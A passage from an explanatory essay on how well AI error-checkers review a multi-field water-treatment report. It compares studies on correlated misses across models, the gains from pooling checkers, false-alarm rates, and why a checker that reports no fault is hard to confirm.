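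Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that examines the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat the other piecewise checkers by more than 8%. They could build it because they knew which relation between the facts might be wrong. In the water report, a figure from one field might be the wrong one for a calculation in another, and somebody has to tell the checker to look for that.

Giving each part of a report to a different AI agent and letting the agents confer is also risky. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested groups of agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds only some of the facts. The groups often failed, although a single agent with all the facts could solve the tasks. The agents could reason well enough, so the failures came from how they exchanged information.

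An AI system has much less reason than a panel of people to divide up the water report. Google's tool gives each agent part of a paper to focus on, but it also gives every agent the full paper. That seems sensible for the city as well.

### Do the author and the checker share mistakes?

An AI checker may be least useful when another AI system wrote the argument. Suppose the system that wrote the water report treated concentration as dose because it was trained on many documents that do the same. A second copy of the model would have been trained on the same documents and might miss the error. A model from another company will have been trained on many of them too, so it might also miss it.

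Running the same model again helps somewhat less than one might hope. In Son and colleagues' test, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in an average run. Four runs together found 37.8%, but would have found about 56% if each run had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error. Litvak ran models three times and found no additional errors.

Different AI systems catch partly different errors, so combining them finds more. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and all eleven systems together caught 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models. Zubeldia and colleagues compared the lists of errors caught by six reviewers or groups of reviewers and found correlations from about 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical lists.

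So the systems partly share their mistakes. If the misses in Litvak's test had been independent, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have caught about 93 errors between them, but it took eleven systems to catch that many. These studies may also understate the problem for AI-written arguments, because they used errors that people had made or that somebody had planted on purpose, rather than unintentional mistakes by an AI author.

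A natural response is to use checkers from several developers. The pooled results support this, but somebody then has to sort many more comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on Litvak's ten papers, compared with 512 from the best system alone. Many of the pooled comments must have been duplicates, and some may have pointed to real faults that Litvak had not planted.

Giving the checkers different evidence may matter more than using models from different developers. SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.7, though SKEPTHICAL used other models too. The correlation between the citation and numerical errors each caught was only about 0.04. SKEPTHICAL did best on citations by reading the cited papers, and Claude Code did best on numbers by writing programs to recalculate them. For the city, one checker with measurements from household taps could be more useful than ten that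 have only the report.

### Why a fault is easier to confirm than its absence

The city can also require an AI checker to state exactly what is wrong, in a form that a person can verify. Google's tool did this with a mathematics paper on Banach spaces. A single run of the model had accepted a false claim in the paper, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A mathematician can confirm such a fault just by checking that the example meets the claim's conditions and contradicts its conclusion, without knowing how the tool found the example or whether the tool is generally reliable.

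A clear objection can also turn a step between fields into questions that specialists can answer within their own fields. Suppose the checker writes that the report uses the concentration at the treatment works as the dose, although by-products may change on the way to the tap. The chemist can say whether they do, and the toxicologist can say whether a change of that size matters. If the checker suggests that the new disinfectant will draw metal from the old pipes, the corrosion engineer can check whether it will, and the toxicologist can check whether the metal would be harmful.

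False alarms take up specialists' time. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to unaltered papers were clearly false, but the figure for mathematical objections was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had tried Google's tool before submitting to two conferences. Only 55.8% at one and 64.8% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Over 90% still found it helpful, presumably because they could reject a bad objection by looking at one passage.

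If the checker reports no fault, a specialist has no particular passage to examine. To confirm the report, they would have to check every step, which no single expert can do. The alternative is to trust the checker, and then its recall, the share of real faults it finds, matters a great deal.

Suppose again that the four seams are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, so the chance that all four hold is 66%. Suppose also that the checker never flags a sound seam. If it catches 70% of bad seams and flags none of these four, the chance that all four hold rises to 88%. If it catches only 20%, the chance rises to just 71%. The better systems typically catch 70% of planted errors, but nobody has measured how many bad seams between fields they catch, so the city can't tell how much a clean report should reassure it.
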